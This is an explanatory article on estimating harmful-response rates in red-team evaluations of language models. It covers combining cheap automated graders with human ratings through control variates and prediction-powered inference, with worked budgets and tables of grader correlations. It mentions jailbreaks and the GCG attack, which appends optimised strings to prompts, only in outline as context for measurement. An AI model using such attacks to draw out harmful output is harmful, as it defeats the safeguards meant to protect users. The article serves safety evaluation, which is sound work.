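# Combining automated graders with human red-team ratings: multi-fidelity control variates and the error in correlations from small pilots

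## Why combine automated graders with human red-team ratings?

Red-teaming a language model means having people or other programs write prompts meant to draw out harmful output. Developers use the results to fix the model or judge how safe it is. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described an early large exercise at the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and make it "behave badly", and collected 38,961 attacks. After each conversation, the attacker rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and even at those wages Ganguli and colleagues considered fully manual red-teaming expensive at scale.

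Some red-teaming needs no statistics. One response with working instructions for a weapon shows that the model can produce them, so Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set aside exercises that serve as an "existence proof". But many evaluations report the harmful-response rate (usually called the "attack success rate" in the literature), which is the share of responses in the red-team set that human raters would call harmful. Developers use this rate to compare two models or to check whether a fix worked.

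Calculating a rate requires a verdict on every response it counts. A human rater can supply this verdict, written Y, which is 1 if the rater judges the response harmful and 0 if not. An automated grader, written F, can also supply one, at almost no cost. The grader may be a list of refusal phrases (any response without one counts as a success for the attacker), a classifier trained on examples of unsafe text, or a second language model instructed to act as judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found classifiers in 39, language-model judges in 35, refusal matching in 14 and human annotation in 13.

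### The quantity to estimate

The target throughout is the mean human rating over a defined set of adversarial prompts and the model's responses to them. A margin of error is meaningless without a defined set, because it describes how much the estimate would vary between samples drawn from that set.

Red-teaming alone does not provide a representative sample of use, because red-teamers look for failures. In the Anthropic exercise, roughly 50 of the 300 or so workers produced about 80% of the attacks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes current exercises as ending once harmful content appears, which leaves a list of successful attacks with no natural denominator for a failure rate. Reusing prompts adds further selection. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed a practitioner who took existing prompts and kept only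 those that an automated classifier said had already elicited harmful responses. A failure rate computed on that collection will be high because of how he selected the prompts.

A rate can still be meaningful, but the evaluator has to fix the set first and then sample from it at random, and the result holds only for that set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows this pattern for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training. It reports refusal rates with 95% intervals on a fixed collection of attacks and warns that performance on such prompts does not represent production traffic.

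Chouldechova and colleagues give the fullest account of what must be specified to define an attack success rate. They list a criterion for success, a distribution over the harmful goals an attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack. The definition must also include how many tries the attacker gets per goal. They discuss a published comparison in which one attack method got a single response per prompt, while the other counted as successful if any of 392 responses succeeded. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try succeeds at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The two reported rates therefore estimated different quantities, and more data would not have made them comparable. Below, an item is one prompt with one recorded response.

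Human ratings serve as the standard here even though they are not very reliable. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the attacks and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 after they reduced the ratings to yes or no; leaving out the original attacker's own rating raised it to at most 0.55. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports harm ratings that differed by 100 points between prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and adds that raters without technical training may be unable to judge an answer about reactors or software exploits. "Unbiased" therefore means only that the average of a random sample of human ratings is centred on the average verdict that this pool of raters, under these instructions, would give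 across the whole set. If the pool is collectively wrong about something, the estimate will be wrong in the same way, and no statistical work on the grader's side can correct it.

### What 300 units buy

All the sections use the same example, in which the true harmful-response rate is 10%. A human rating costs 1 unit, a grader call costs 0.001 unit, and the budget is 300 units. The set is much larger than 300 items, and producing the responses costs nothing extra.

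Suppose the evaluator spends everything on people and obtains 300 ratings of randomly chosen items. The *variance* of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the *standard deviation* is the square root of that. For a rating that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p), here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the standard deviation is 0.3. The *standard error* of an estimate is the standard deviation it would show over many repetitions of the whole sampling exercise. For the average of n independent ratings it equals the standard deviation of one rating divided by √n:

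0.3 / √300 ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7 percentage points.

This figure already includes disagreement between raters, provided each item gets one rating from a randomly assigned rater. A 0-or-1 rating with mean 0.1 has variance 0.09 whatever the source of the variation.

A standard error of 1.7 points is large relative to a rate of 10%. The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 6.6% to 13.4%. Halving its width would take 1,200 ratings. If a developer rates 300 responses from an old model and 300 from a new one whose true rate is 8%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, which is larger than the 2-point improvement.

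Now suppose the evaluator spends the 300 units on the grader instead, which pays for 300,000 calls. *Bias* is the gap between what an estimate averages to over many repetitions and the target. Chouldechova and colleagues write the grader's expected rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Take a fairly good grader with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%. Its expected rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.125. The standard error over 300,000 calls is a mere 0.06 points, but the estimate settles on 12.5% when the answer is 10%. That is a worse result than 300 human ratings would typically give, from a thousand times as many verdicts, and the grader's scores alone contain no sign of the problem.

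### Bias and correlation are different faults

Whether a biased grader can still help depends on how closely its scores follow the human ratings from item to item. The *covariance* of Y and F is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the Pearson *correlation*, ρ, which lies between −1 and 1. For two yes-or-no verdicts, the covariance is the share of items where both are 1, minus the product of the shares where each is 1. In the illustrative example, the grader and the human raters both mark the same 8% of items as harmful, so the covariance is 0.08 − 0.10 × 0.125 = 0.0675, and ρ = 0.0675 / (0.300 × 0.331) ≈ 0.68.

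Real graders vary considerably in both respects. Wan and colleagues ran eight of them on the same 1,040 responses, which came from two open-weight models attacked with GCG, a method that appends an optimised string of characters to the prompt. By the human labels, 48 responses (4.6%) were harmful. For the two models separately, the human rates were 4.2% and 5.0%, and the graders' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Wan and colleagues reported the numbers of false positives and false negatives for four of the graders, from which the flagged rate and the correlation can be calculated.

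| Grader | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Other responses flagged | Flagged rate | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 0.70 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 0.80 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.67 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 0.21 |

Of the four graders, OpenAI Moderation comes closest to the human rate of 4.6% but is the least informative. It missed most of the harmful responses and flagged a similar number of others, so its errors nearly cancelled in the total. Llama Guard 3 overstates the rate by more, but its verdicts follow the human ones closely. This makes it the better grader to combine with human ratings, even though OpenAI Moderation might look like the better replacement for them. A modest number of human ratings can measure and remove a steady offset, but a grader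 whose errors on individual items follow no consistent pattern adds little. These correlations are rough because they rest on 48 harmful responses and one annotator, the study's first author. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as one explicit reference, not as ground truth.

The grader scores a very large sample of items, and people rate a small random part of it. Each item with both verdicts is a paired item. If the grader flags 12.5% of the large sample but 15% of the items that people rated, the rated items are probably a little worse than the whole sample by chance. The evaluator should then lower the average human rating somewhat, by an amount that depends on the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ratings. Because the rated items are drawn at random from the same sample, the correction is zero on average, whatever the grader's bias. It can therefore reduce the variance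 of the estimate without shifting its expected value away from that of the human ratings.

The evidence suggests that a grader's errors depend on the model and the subject matter, so an evaluator can't measure its bias once on some benchmark and subtract it from then on. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, human labels showed little difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3, but the HarmBench classifier put them at 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation put them in the opposite order, at 3.5% and 7.7%. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet its expected rates are 60% and 46% because its mistakes raise one rate and lower the other. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found language-model judges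 more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The human ratings that anchor the estimate therefore have to come from the set and the model under evaluation.

### One idea under several names

The technique is much older than language models. People who run simulations call it the method of control variates. They record a second quantity that is correlated with the quantity of interest and whose mean they already know. They can then see how far their estimate of the second quantity's mean is from the true value, and they use that error to correct their estimate of the quantity of interest.

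Engineers adopted control variates for problems in which an accurate computer model takes hours to run and a crude one takes moments. The survey *Modern Monte Carlo Methods for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation* (2020) traces this method, multi-fidelity Monte Carlo, to work by Ng and Willcox in 2014. In *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation* (2016), Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger extended it to any number of crude models and worked out how many times to run each model on a given budget. Their estimate is unbiased even without any guarantee of the crude models' accuracy, because it always includes some runs of the accurate one. They also noted that the information sources can be something other than computer models, such as expert opinions. A red-team evaluation fits their scheme, with the human rater in place of the accurate model.

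Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied control variates to evaluating generated text. They combined expensive crowdworker judgements of summaries and answers to questions with cheap automatic scores such as ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference text. Their target was the mean human judgement over a fixed set of system outputs, the same kind of target as here. The savings were small.

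Five years later the idea returned in machine learning as prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave methods for computing confidence intervals on means, quantiles and regression coefficients from a few trusted measurements and many machine-learning predictions. They acknowledged that their estimator for a mean is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. It applies the grader's correction at full strength, so with a poor grader it can do worse than an estimate that ignores the grader. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiplied the correction by a weight fitted to the data. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, connect PPI explicitly to control variates and to the work of Chaganty and colleagues. They address the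 setting that matters here, with a costly human annotator, cheaper automated raters and a fixed budget.

When used to estimate the mean of a set of ratings, these estimators are similar enough that results about one usually carry over to another. They differ mainly in what they assume. Chaganty and colleagues assume that the automatic score is free, so its mean over the whole set is known, while Peherstorfer and colleagues include the cost of both sources and divide the budget between them. PPI fixes the weight at 1, and PPI++ estimates it. The grader in the running example costs 0.001 unit a call, so it is nearly free.

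## How are the two kinds of rating weighted, and what is the most they can save?

The more extra harm an extra flag from the grader indicates, the more the grader's verdicts should shift the average human rating. A short calculation gives the size of this shift and the number of grader calls worth buying. It assumes the correlation ρ is known, although in practice a pilot sample provides only an estimate.

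### The estimator and its best weight

Draw N items at random and have the grader score all of them. Have people rate the first n, so that the paired items are part of the graded ones. Write Ȳ(n) for the average human rating of the paired items, F̄(n) for the grader's average on those same items, and F̄(N) for its average on all N. The combined estimate is

Ȳ(n) + λ [F̄(N) − F̄(n)].

This is the two-source case of the estimator of Peherstorfer and colleagues. It is unbiased for any weight λ fixed in advance. The paired items are a random subset of the N items, so F̄(n) and F̄(N) have the same expected value, the grader's mean over the whole set. The difference in brackets therefore has an expected value of zero, which leaves the expected value of Ȳ(n), the mean human rating. Chaganty and colleagues show that fitting λ to the same ratings introduces a small bias, which shrinks in proportion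 to 1/n, faster than the standard error does.

For the variance, the overlap between the two grader averages needs some care. F̄(N) is itself a weighted average of F̄(n) and the grader's average on the N − n items that nobody rated. The bracket therefore equals (1 − n/N) times the gap between the unrated items' average and F̄(n). Those two averages come from different items and are independent, so the variance of the bracket works out at σ_F² (1/n − 1/N), where σ_F is the standard deviation of the grader's scores. Its covariance with Ȳ(n) comes only from the F̄(n) part, and equals −ρ σ_Y σ_F (1/n − 1/N). Putting the pieces together,

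variance = σ_Y²/n + (1/n − 1/N)(λ² σ_F² − 2λρ σ_Y σ_F),

which agrees with the lemma in Peherstorfer and colleagues. The first term is the variance of n human ratings alone. The second is the grader's contribution, and it vanishes when N = n. A grader is useful only if it scores items that people have not rated.

As a function of λ the variance is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

λ* = ρ σ_Y / σ_F,

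which is the covariance of Y and F divided by the variance of F. In the running example this is 0.0675 / 0.1094 ≈ 0.62. For yes-or-no verdicts the number has a concrete meaning. People would call 64% of the flagged items harmful and 2.3% of the unflagged ones, and λ* is the difference between those two shares. Each surplus flag among the paired items signals, on average, 0.62 of a surplus harmful response. If the grader flags 15% of the paired items but 12.5% of all the graded ones, the correction is 0.62 × (12.5 − 15) ≈ −1.5 points, and an average human rating of 12% becomes an estimate of 10.5%.

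Reversing the subtraction to F̄(n) − F̄(N) while keeping the same positive weight would push the estimate further from the truth. With about 29 graded items per human rating, its variance would be 2.3 times that of an estimate from the human ratings alone.

### Dividing the budget

At the best weight the variance simplifies to

σ_Y² [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N].

The grader's scores account for a share ρ² of the variance in human ratings, and that share averages out over all N graded items. The remaining 1 − ρ² averages out over only the n items that people rated.

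Let a human rating cost c_H and a grader call c_G, so that the whole exercise costs n c_H + N c_G. Multiplying variance by cost gives a quantity that depends on N and n only through their ratio, R = N/n:

σ_Y² [(1 − ρ²) c_H + ρ² c_G + (1 − ρ²) c_G R + ρ² c_H / R].

The third term rises with R and the fourth falls. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best allocation:

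N/n = √( c_H ρ² / (c_G (1 − ρ²)) ).

Human ratings alone have a variance-times-cost of σ_Y² c_H. Dividing the minimum by that gives the variance ratio at equal cost:

variance ratio = ( √(1 − ρ²) + √(ρ² c_G / c_H) )².

Peherstorfer and colleagues prove that no other combination of weight and sample sizes does better with this estimator. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) gives the same allocation and ratio.

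For the running example, ρ² is 0.463 and c_H/c_G is 1,000, so N/n is about 29. The budget of 300 units then covers 291 human ratings and roughly 8,550 grader calls. Spending the cost of nine human ratings on grader calls reduces the variance to 57% of what 300 human ratings alone would give. The standard error falls from 1.7 to 1.3 points, and the 95% interval around a rate of 10% narrows from 6.6–13.4% to 7.4–12.6%. The table shows how these savings vary with the correlation, for the same budget and rate.

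| Correlation | Graded items per human rating | Human ratings bought | Variance ratio | Standard error (points) | Human ratings needed alone for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grader | – | 300 | 1 | 1.7 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 295 | 0.78 | 1.5 | 386 |
| 0.68 | 29 | 291 | 0.57 | 1.3 | 527 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 282 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 1,391 |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so a mediocre grader helps much less than one might expect from its correlation. For two of the graders that Wan and colleagues tested, the formula gives a ratio of 0.39 for Llama Guard 3 (correlation 0.80) and 0.97 for OpenAI Moderation (correlation 0.21).

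An evaluator can be far from the best allocation without losing much. In the running example, the variance ratio is 0.57 at the best allocation, 0.59 with 10 graded items per human rating, and 0.60 with 100. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) similarly found that, in simulations with 50 human-labelled items, the benefit of adding machine-scored items levelled off at around 10 to 20 per label.

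Dropping the square root from the allocation formula is a much larger error. The formula would then give 862 graded items per human rating, so nearly half the budget would go to the grader and the 300 units would buy only 161 human ratings. The variance ratio would be 1 + c_G/c_H, here 1.001, for every value of ρ, so the mistake would cancel the whole gain.

Two conditions decide whether to use the grader at all. The allocation formula applies only when it gives N/n above 1, because the paired items are themselves graded. Stanley, Coons and colleagues (2026), in *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling*, write this as c_H/c_G > 1/ρ² − 1. At a cost ratio of 1,000, any correlation above 0.03 satisfies it. But the grader also has to earn back what its calls cost, including those on the paired items, so the variance ratio itself has to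 be below 1. Solving for the correlation gives

|ρ| > 2√w / (1 + w), where w = c_G/c_H.

For the running example the threshold is 0.06, so almost any grader passes. The threshold rises quickly with the grader's price. If a call cost a tenth as much as a human rating, as it might with a large model that reasons at length about each response, the threshold would be 0.57. The running example's grader would still pass, but its variance ratio would be 0.90, a gain that hardly justifies the extra work.

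Combined estimates also make comparisons between models more precise, though perhaps by less than a developer would hope. For the two models with true rates of 10% and 8%, they cut the standard error of the difference from 2.3 points to about 1.8 for the same money, which is still close to the 2-point improvement. If both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can apply the estimator to the difference on each prompt. Chen and colleagues show that the correlation that then matters is between the difference in human ratings and the difference in grader scores. This correlation can be higher or lower than the one for either model separately.

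### From error rates to a correlation

Documentation for a grader usually reports error rates and seldom a correlation. For yes-or-no verdicts the conversion is simple. Let p be the harmful-response rate. TPR and FPR are the grader's true and false positive rates, which documentation may list as sensitivity and one minus specificity. The grader's flagged rate is

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Both verdicts are positive on a share TPR × p of the items, so the covariance is TPR × p − p × q, the form that Chen and colleagues give. Substituting for q turns it into p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

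ρ = (TPR − FPR) × √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) ).

In the running example this is 0.75 × √(0.09 / 0.1094) ≈ 0.68, as before.

The formula shows that the correlation depends on both the grader and the set of responses. If the tested model improves until only 1% of its responses are harmful, and the grader's error rates stay the same, the correlation drops to 0.32 and the variance ratio rises to 0.92. The grader then flags 5.75% of responses, and about six in seven of those flags are false alarms.

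Chen and colleagues had this problem with real data when they planned a study of melanoma prevalence from skin images, 1.8% of which showed a melanoma. Their three classifiers ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion 72% to 83% of the time, but ρ² was below 0.05 for all of them. Even with 10,000 machine-scored images, the best classifier reduced the number of pathology-confirmed labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296.

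When harm is rare, avoiding false alarms raises a grader's correlation with human ratings more than catching every case does. At a harmful-response rate of 1%, raising the running example's TPR from 80% to 100% lifts the correlation only from 0.32 to 0.40. Cutting its FPR from 5% to 0.5% lifts it to 0.70. A developer who tunes a grader to miss nothing, which is sensible for a filter that blocks harmful output, may therefore make it poorly suited to combining with human ratings.

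### Constant bias, PPI and PPI++

The formulas need no correction for the grader's bias. If every grader score rose by the same amount, F̄(N) and F̄(n) would rise equally and their difference would not change, provided the same grader scored all the items. Stretching the scale has no effect either, because the weight shrinks in proportion. Only errors that vary from item to item reduce the savings, because they lower ρ.

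A constant offset in the grader's scores does no harm if the number of human ratings is fixed beforehand, but it can matter otherwise. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) analyses a design in which each item goes to a human with some fixed probability and the grader's correction has weight 1. The number of rated items then varies by chance, and so does the total bias that the human ratings remove. The paper's allocation rule uses the average squared difference between the two ratings, which includes any constant offset, instead of their correlation. The rule is to ignore the grader once this average exceeds roughly the variance of the human ratings. In the running example the average is 0.065 and the variance is 0.09, so the grader is kept. Adding 0.5 to every grader score would raise the average to 0.34, and the rule would then discard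 the grader even though it is exactly as informative as before.

PPI is the λ = 1 case of the same formulas. The variance is a parabola in λ with its minimum at λ*. It equals the variance of human ratings alone at λ = 0 and again at 2λ*, so a weight of 1 helps only when λ* is above one half. In the running example, λ* is 0.62, just above that threshold. If automated grading were free, PPI would bring the variance to 72% of that of human ratings alone, while the best weight would bring it to 54%. At a harmful-response rate of 1%, however, λ* is only 0.14, and PPI would have about five times the variance of human ratings alone. PPI++ avoids this by fitting the weight instead of fixing it at 1.

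The two literatures also count items differently. In PPI and PPI++ the N graded items are usually a separate sample that excludes the n paired ones. The best weight then has an extra factor, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show for PPI++:

λ* = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + n/N) σ_F²),

and the variance is (σ_Y²/n)(1 − ρ² N/(n + N)). The smaller weight offsets a larger bracket: F̄(N) no longer includes the paired items, so it differs from F̄(n) by more. Count all the graded items together and the two versions give the same estimate with the same variance. In the running example 8,550 graded items in total leave about 8,260 outside the paired sample, and the weight changes from 0.62 to 0.60. The factor matters when the graded sample is not much larger than the rated one. With equal numbers in the two separate samples, it halves the weight.

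### The ceiling

As grader calls become cheaper, the second term in the variance ratio shrinks toward zero and the ratio approaches 1 − ρ². This limit sets the most the grader can save, however many items it scores. In the running example the limit is 0.54, and the evaluator already reaches 0.57 at 0.001 unit a call. A cheaper grader would therefore save almost nothing more, and only a higher correlation would help. Chaganty and colleagues note that halving the number of human ratings requires a correlation of at least 0.71, even when the automatic score is free.

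When the evaluation set is small, the savings can come close to the maximum. For a set of 2,000 responses, running the automated grader on every response uses 2 units of the budget and gives the grader's exact mean over the set. The remaining 298 units go to human ratings, which gives a variance ratio of 0.54.

The ceiling also explains why control variates look so much more powerful in engineering. In a test by Peherstorfer and colleagues on the bending of a damaged plate, the crudest of five approximate models had a correlation of 0.998 with the accurate model and needed less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation. Combining just these two models would give a variance ratio of about 0.005. No grader in the comparison by Wan and colleagues has a correlation close to 0.998.

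Chen and colleagues explain that 1 − ρ² is the bound for every estimator that is unbiased in large samples, provided both verdicts are yes or no and the rated items are a uniform random sample. A grader that gives a numerical score can allow further savings. For example, if people see no harm in anything that scores below 7 out of 10 and harm in nearly everything above it, a straight line fits the ratings badly. The best quantity to use as F is then the expected human rating at each score, which the evaluator can estimate from the paired items.

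Choosing which items people rate is another way to save more. The cost-optimal policy of Angelopoulos and colleagues sends an item to a human more often when the grader is likely to be wrong about it, and reweights the ratings to keep the estimate unbiased. The simplest version is stratified sampling, which here means sampling flagged and unflagged items separately. In the running example, people would overturn the grader's verdict on 36% of flagged items but only 2.3% of unflagged ones. Rating flagged items about three times as often as unflagged ones would lower the limit from 0.54 to 0.40, assuming that grading is free and the error rates are known.

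Disagreement among the raters also limits the savings, however good the grader is. Chaganty and colleagues split the variance of human ratings into a part from real differences between items and a part from disagreement between people rating the same item. A grader can predict only the first part. When their crowdworkers judged whether answers to questions were correct, the second part was 0.14 out of a total of 0.29, so even a perfect grader could have cut the variance by only about half.

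For yes-or-no ratings in a large sample, Fleiss's kappa equals the share of variance that comes from differences between items, so ρ² cannot exceed kappa. In the Anthropic exercise that Ganguli and colleagues described, kappa for yes-or-no ratings was 0.49. With ratings like those, no grader could have a correlation above 0.70 with a single rater's verdict, or a variance ratio below 0.51. Llama Guard 3 could reach a correlation of 0.80 because a single annotator supplied all the labels, so there was no disagreement between raters.

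Averaging several ratings per item would raise the correlation but would not improve the estimate for the same money. Rating the same response again reduces only the variance due to rater disagreement, while rating a new response also reduces the variance due to differences between responses. Clearer instructions would help more. Chaganty and colleagues cut the disagreement variance to about a third by asking workers to edit a summary until it was acceptable and measuring how much they changed, instead of asking for a score.

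## How much human rating has been saved in practice?

If grading were free, the grader in the running example would let an evaluator drop 46% of the human ratings without losing precision. Most measured savings are much smaller, and they come from work on summaries, chatbot preferences and translations. When grading is free, the share of ratings saved equals ρ², so the correlation ρ between the grader and human ratings is the square root of the measured saving.

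### Savings measured on other tasks

Chaganty and colleagues found savings of only 7% to 13% in human judgements, which implies correlations of 0.26 to 0.36. Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE penalise correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. Of the 1,455 distinct answers to questions, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5.

Language models make better graders than word counts, but the savings on preference data are modest. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated how often people prefer one chatbot's response to another's. They used about 33,000 human votes on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, and about 3,360 on six models from a smaller benchmark, MT Bench. They computed the squared correlation between the votes and the grader's predicted preference for each pair of models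 with at least 100 votes, then averaged over the pairs. The best off-the-shelf graders on Chatbot Arena were GPT-4 and an 8-billion-parameter reward model (a model trained to score responses as people would), which each saved 12.2% of human ratings.

Fine-tuning on human votes helped more than switching to a larger grader. It raised the saving from another reward model of the same size from 8.3% to 24.8% on Chatbot Arena, and from 7.5% to 12.6% on MT Bench. Zhou and colleagues left one chatbot out of the training data at a time and tested the grader on comparisons involving that chatbot, so the gain extended to chatbots whose responses the grader had not seen. The 24.8% does not count the votes used for training, so it is a real saving only for a developer who already has such votes or will evaluate enough later models to make up for the votes used.

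Zhou and colleagues also ran the complete procedure 1,000 times on resampled votes, fitting the weight each time, and the error fell almost exactly as ρ² predicted. In another test, they replaced the human voters with GPT-4. A reward model with 2 billion parameters then reduced the number of GPT-4 verdicts needed on Chatbot Arena by 22.8%, compared with 10.6% for human votes. Disagreement among the human voters may explain part of that difference.

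Savings in machine translation are similar. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared 25 to 35 automatic metrics on each of six datasets. They estimated the difference in human scores between two systems that translated the same texts, so ρ here is the correlation between score differences. The best metric saved between 9.3% and 18.6% of the human annotation, depending on the dataset. With few exceptions, the metrics with the highest ρ² also most reduced the number of human scores a test needs to detect the true difference 80% of the time.

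| Judgement | Automated grader | Human ratings saved | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of summaries, correctness of answers | Word overlap, sentence similarity | 7–13% | 0.26–0.36 |
| Preference between chatbot responses | Off-the-shelf language models | 5.7–12.2% | 0.24–0.35 |
| Preference between chatbot responses | Fine-tuned reward models | 10.9–24.8% | 0.33–0.50 |
| Difference between two translations | Best metric in each dataset | 9.3–18.6% | 0.30–0.43 |

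A developer who learns that a grader ranks models in the same order as people do still knows little about how many human ratings it will save. In the Japanese–English translation data, the average scores that the word-overlap metric BLEU gave 17 systems had a correlation of 0.94 with their average human scores, yet BLEU saved only 1.6% of the human scores. The saving depends on how well the two sets of scores correlate sentence by sentence, and BLEU's errors on individual sentences cancel out in an average over a thousand of them.

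Giving both systems the same texts often saved more human scores than any metric did. Gao and colleagues calculated that using different texts for the two systems would raise the variance of a human-only comparison by 16% to 181%. Sharing the texts therefore saved roughly 14% to 64% of the human scores. The equivalent in red-team evaluation is to send both models the same prompts, at no extra cost.

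### Agreement between safety graders and people

None of these studies measured a saving on red-team responses. Safety evaluators have to infer it from validation samples, in which people re-rate some of the responses a grader has scored. Most validation studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. For yes-or-no verdicts, a positive kappa is never larger than the correlation, and equals it when the grader and the people flag the same share of responses. The square of a positive kappa is therefore a lower limit on the saving for a set with the same mix of responses as the validation sample.

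Published values of kappa between automated graders and people differ widely. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports 0.86 between a Claude model and one human annotator on 185 responses. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports 0.81 to 0.84 for native speakers of Marathi, Hindi and Bengali, who worked from the same guidelines as the grader. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two language-model judges and three people rated a balanced sample of 80 items, and kappa between a judge and a person averaged 0.74 on final responses. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a grader with two experts on the safety of mental-health counselling responses and found a kappa of 0.33 to 0.39.

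*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives enough detail to calculate the correlation between the grader's verdicts and human ones. Two safety experts rated 270 responses. The grader matched the human verdict on 234, missed 26 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10. Together with the reported precision of 94.4%, these counts imply that it caught about 87% of the harmful responses (its sensitivity) and passed about 87% of the harmless ones (its specificity). The correlation is about 0.69. The paper reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, which divides the misses by all 270 responses. Dividing by only the harmful responses gives about 13%.

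| Study | Human standard | Kappa | Saving on a set with the same mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Single Canonical Prompts* | One annotator, 185 responses | 0.86 | At least 74% |
| *IndicSafeEval* | Native speakers, three languages | 0.81–0.84 | At least 65–71% |
| *Chain of Risk* | Three people, 80 items | 0.74 | At least 55% |
| *Safe in the Future* | Two experts, 270 responses | – | About 48% (from the correlation) |
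| *MHSafeEval* | Two experts | 0.33–0.39 | At least 11–15% |

Most of these figures are far above the savings on preference data. That is plausible, since people can often judge whether a response contains dangerous instructions more easily than which of two good answers is better. But the last column doesn't predict the savings in a real evaluation, mainly because validation samples tend to contain many more harmful responses. In *Safe in the Future*, people judged about 72% of the sample harmful. If the same grader kept its sensitivity and specificity on a set where 10% of responses were harmful, as in the running example, its correlation would drop to about 0.54 and the saving would fall from 48% to about 29%.

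Even that conversion fails if the evaluators chose the validation items by the grader's verdict, as they may when they want enough harmful examples and have no human labels yet. If they took equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses in the running example, the grader would appear to catch 97% of the harmful responses instead of 80%, and to pass 73% of the harmless ones instead of 95%. This kind of selection does not change the shares of flagged and of unflagged responses that people call harmful, here 64% and 2.3%. An evaluator can recover the correlation by combining these two shares with the grader's flagged rate on the full set.

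Raw percentage agreement is even less informative. The grader in *MHSafeEval* agreed with the experts on 78% to 87% of responses and caught more than 91% of the harmful ones, but its kappa was below 0.4. When most items in a sample are harmful, a grader that flags nearly everything will agree with people most of the time, as will one that flags almost nothing when harm is rare. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, judges from two vendors gave the same verdict on 95.2% of 250 responses, with a kappa of 0.67.

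Agreement also varies with the type of harm. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o with human annotators and found a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. Automated graders' ratings also differ from one another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three widely used safety models in pairs and found kappas of 0.47 to 0.66. An evaluator who replaces one grader with another can't assume that the correlation with human ratings stays the same.

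The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tested language-model judges against human labels on responses to adversarial prompts. The researchers balanced the data so that every combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The judges were consistently poor at scoring the harmful responses higher, and individual judges' scores had no consistent relation to the human ratings. Balancing makes this test harder than an ordinary evaluation set, because judges get no credit for noticing that one model or attack produces more harm than another. Still, the result fits with the findings of Wan and colleagues, whose graders had correlations ranging from 0.21 to 0.80 on a single set of attacked models. A published kappa is thus a weak basis for planning, and the evaluator needs some paired items from the evaluation itself.

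### How rater disagreement limits the saving

Validation studies often accept a grader if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* reports that its judges met or exceeded this standard on every measure. A grader can do better than match human agreement. With the kappa of 0.49 from the Anthropic exercise, two raters' verdicts on the same response have a correlation of about 0.49, because both contain individual noise. A perfect grader's verdicts would not contain this noise, so their correlation with one rater's verdicts could reach 0.70. A grader that only matched human agreement would save 24% of the ratings, about half of the 49% that is possible.

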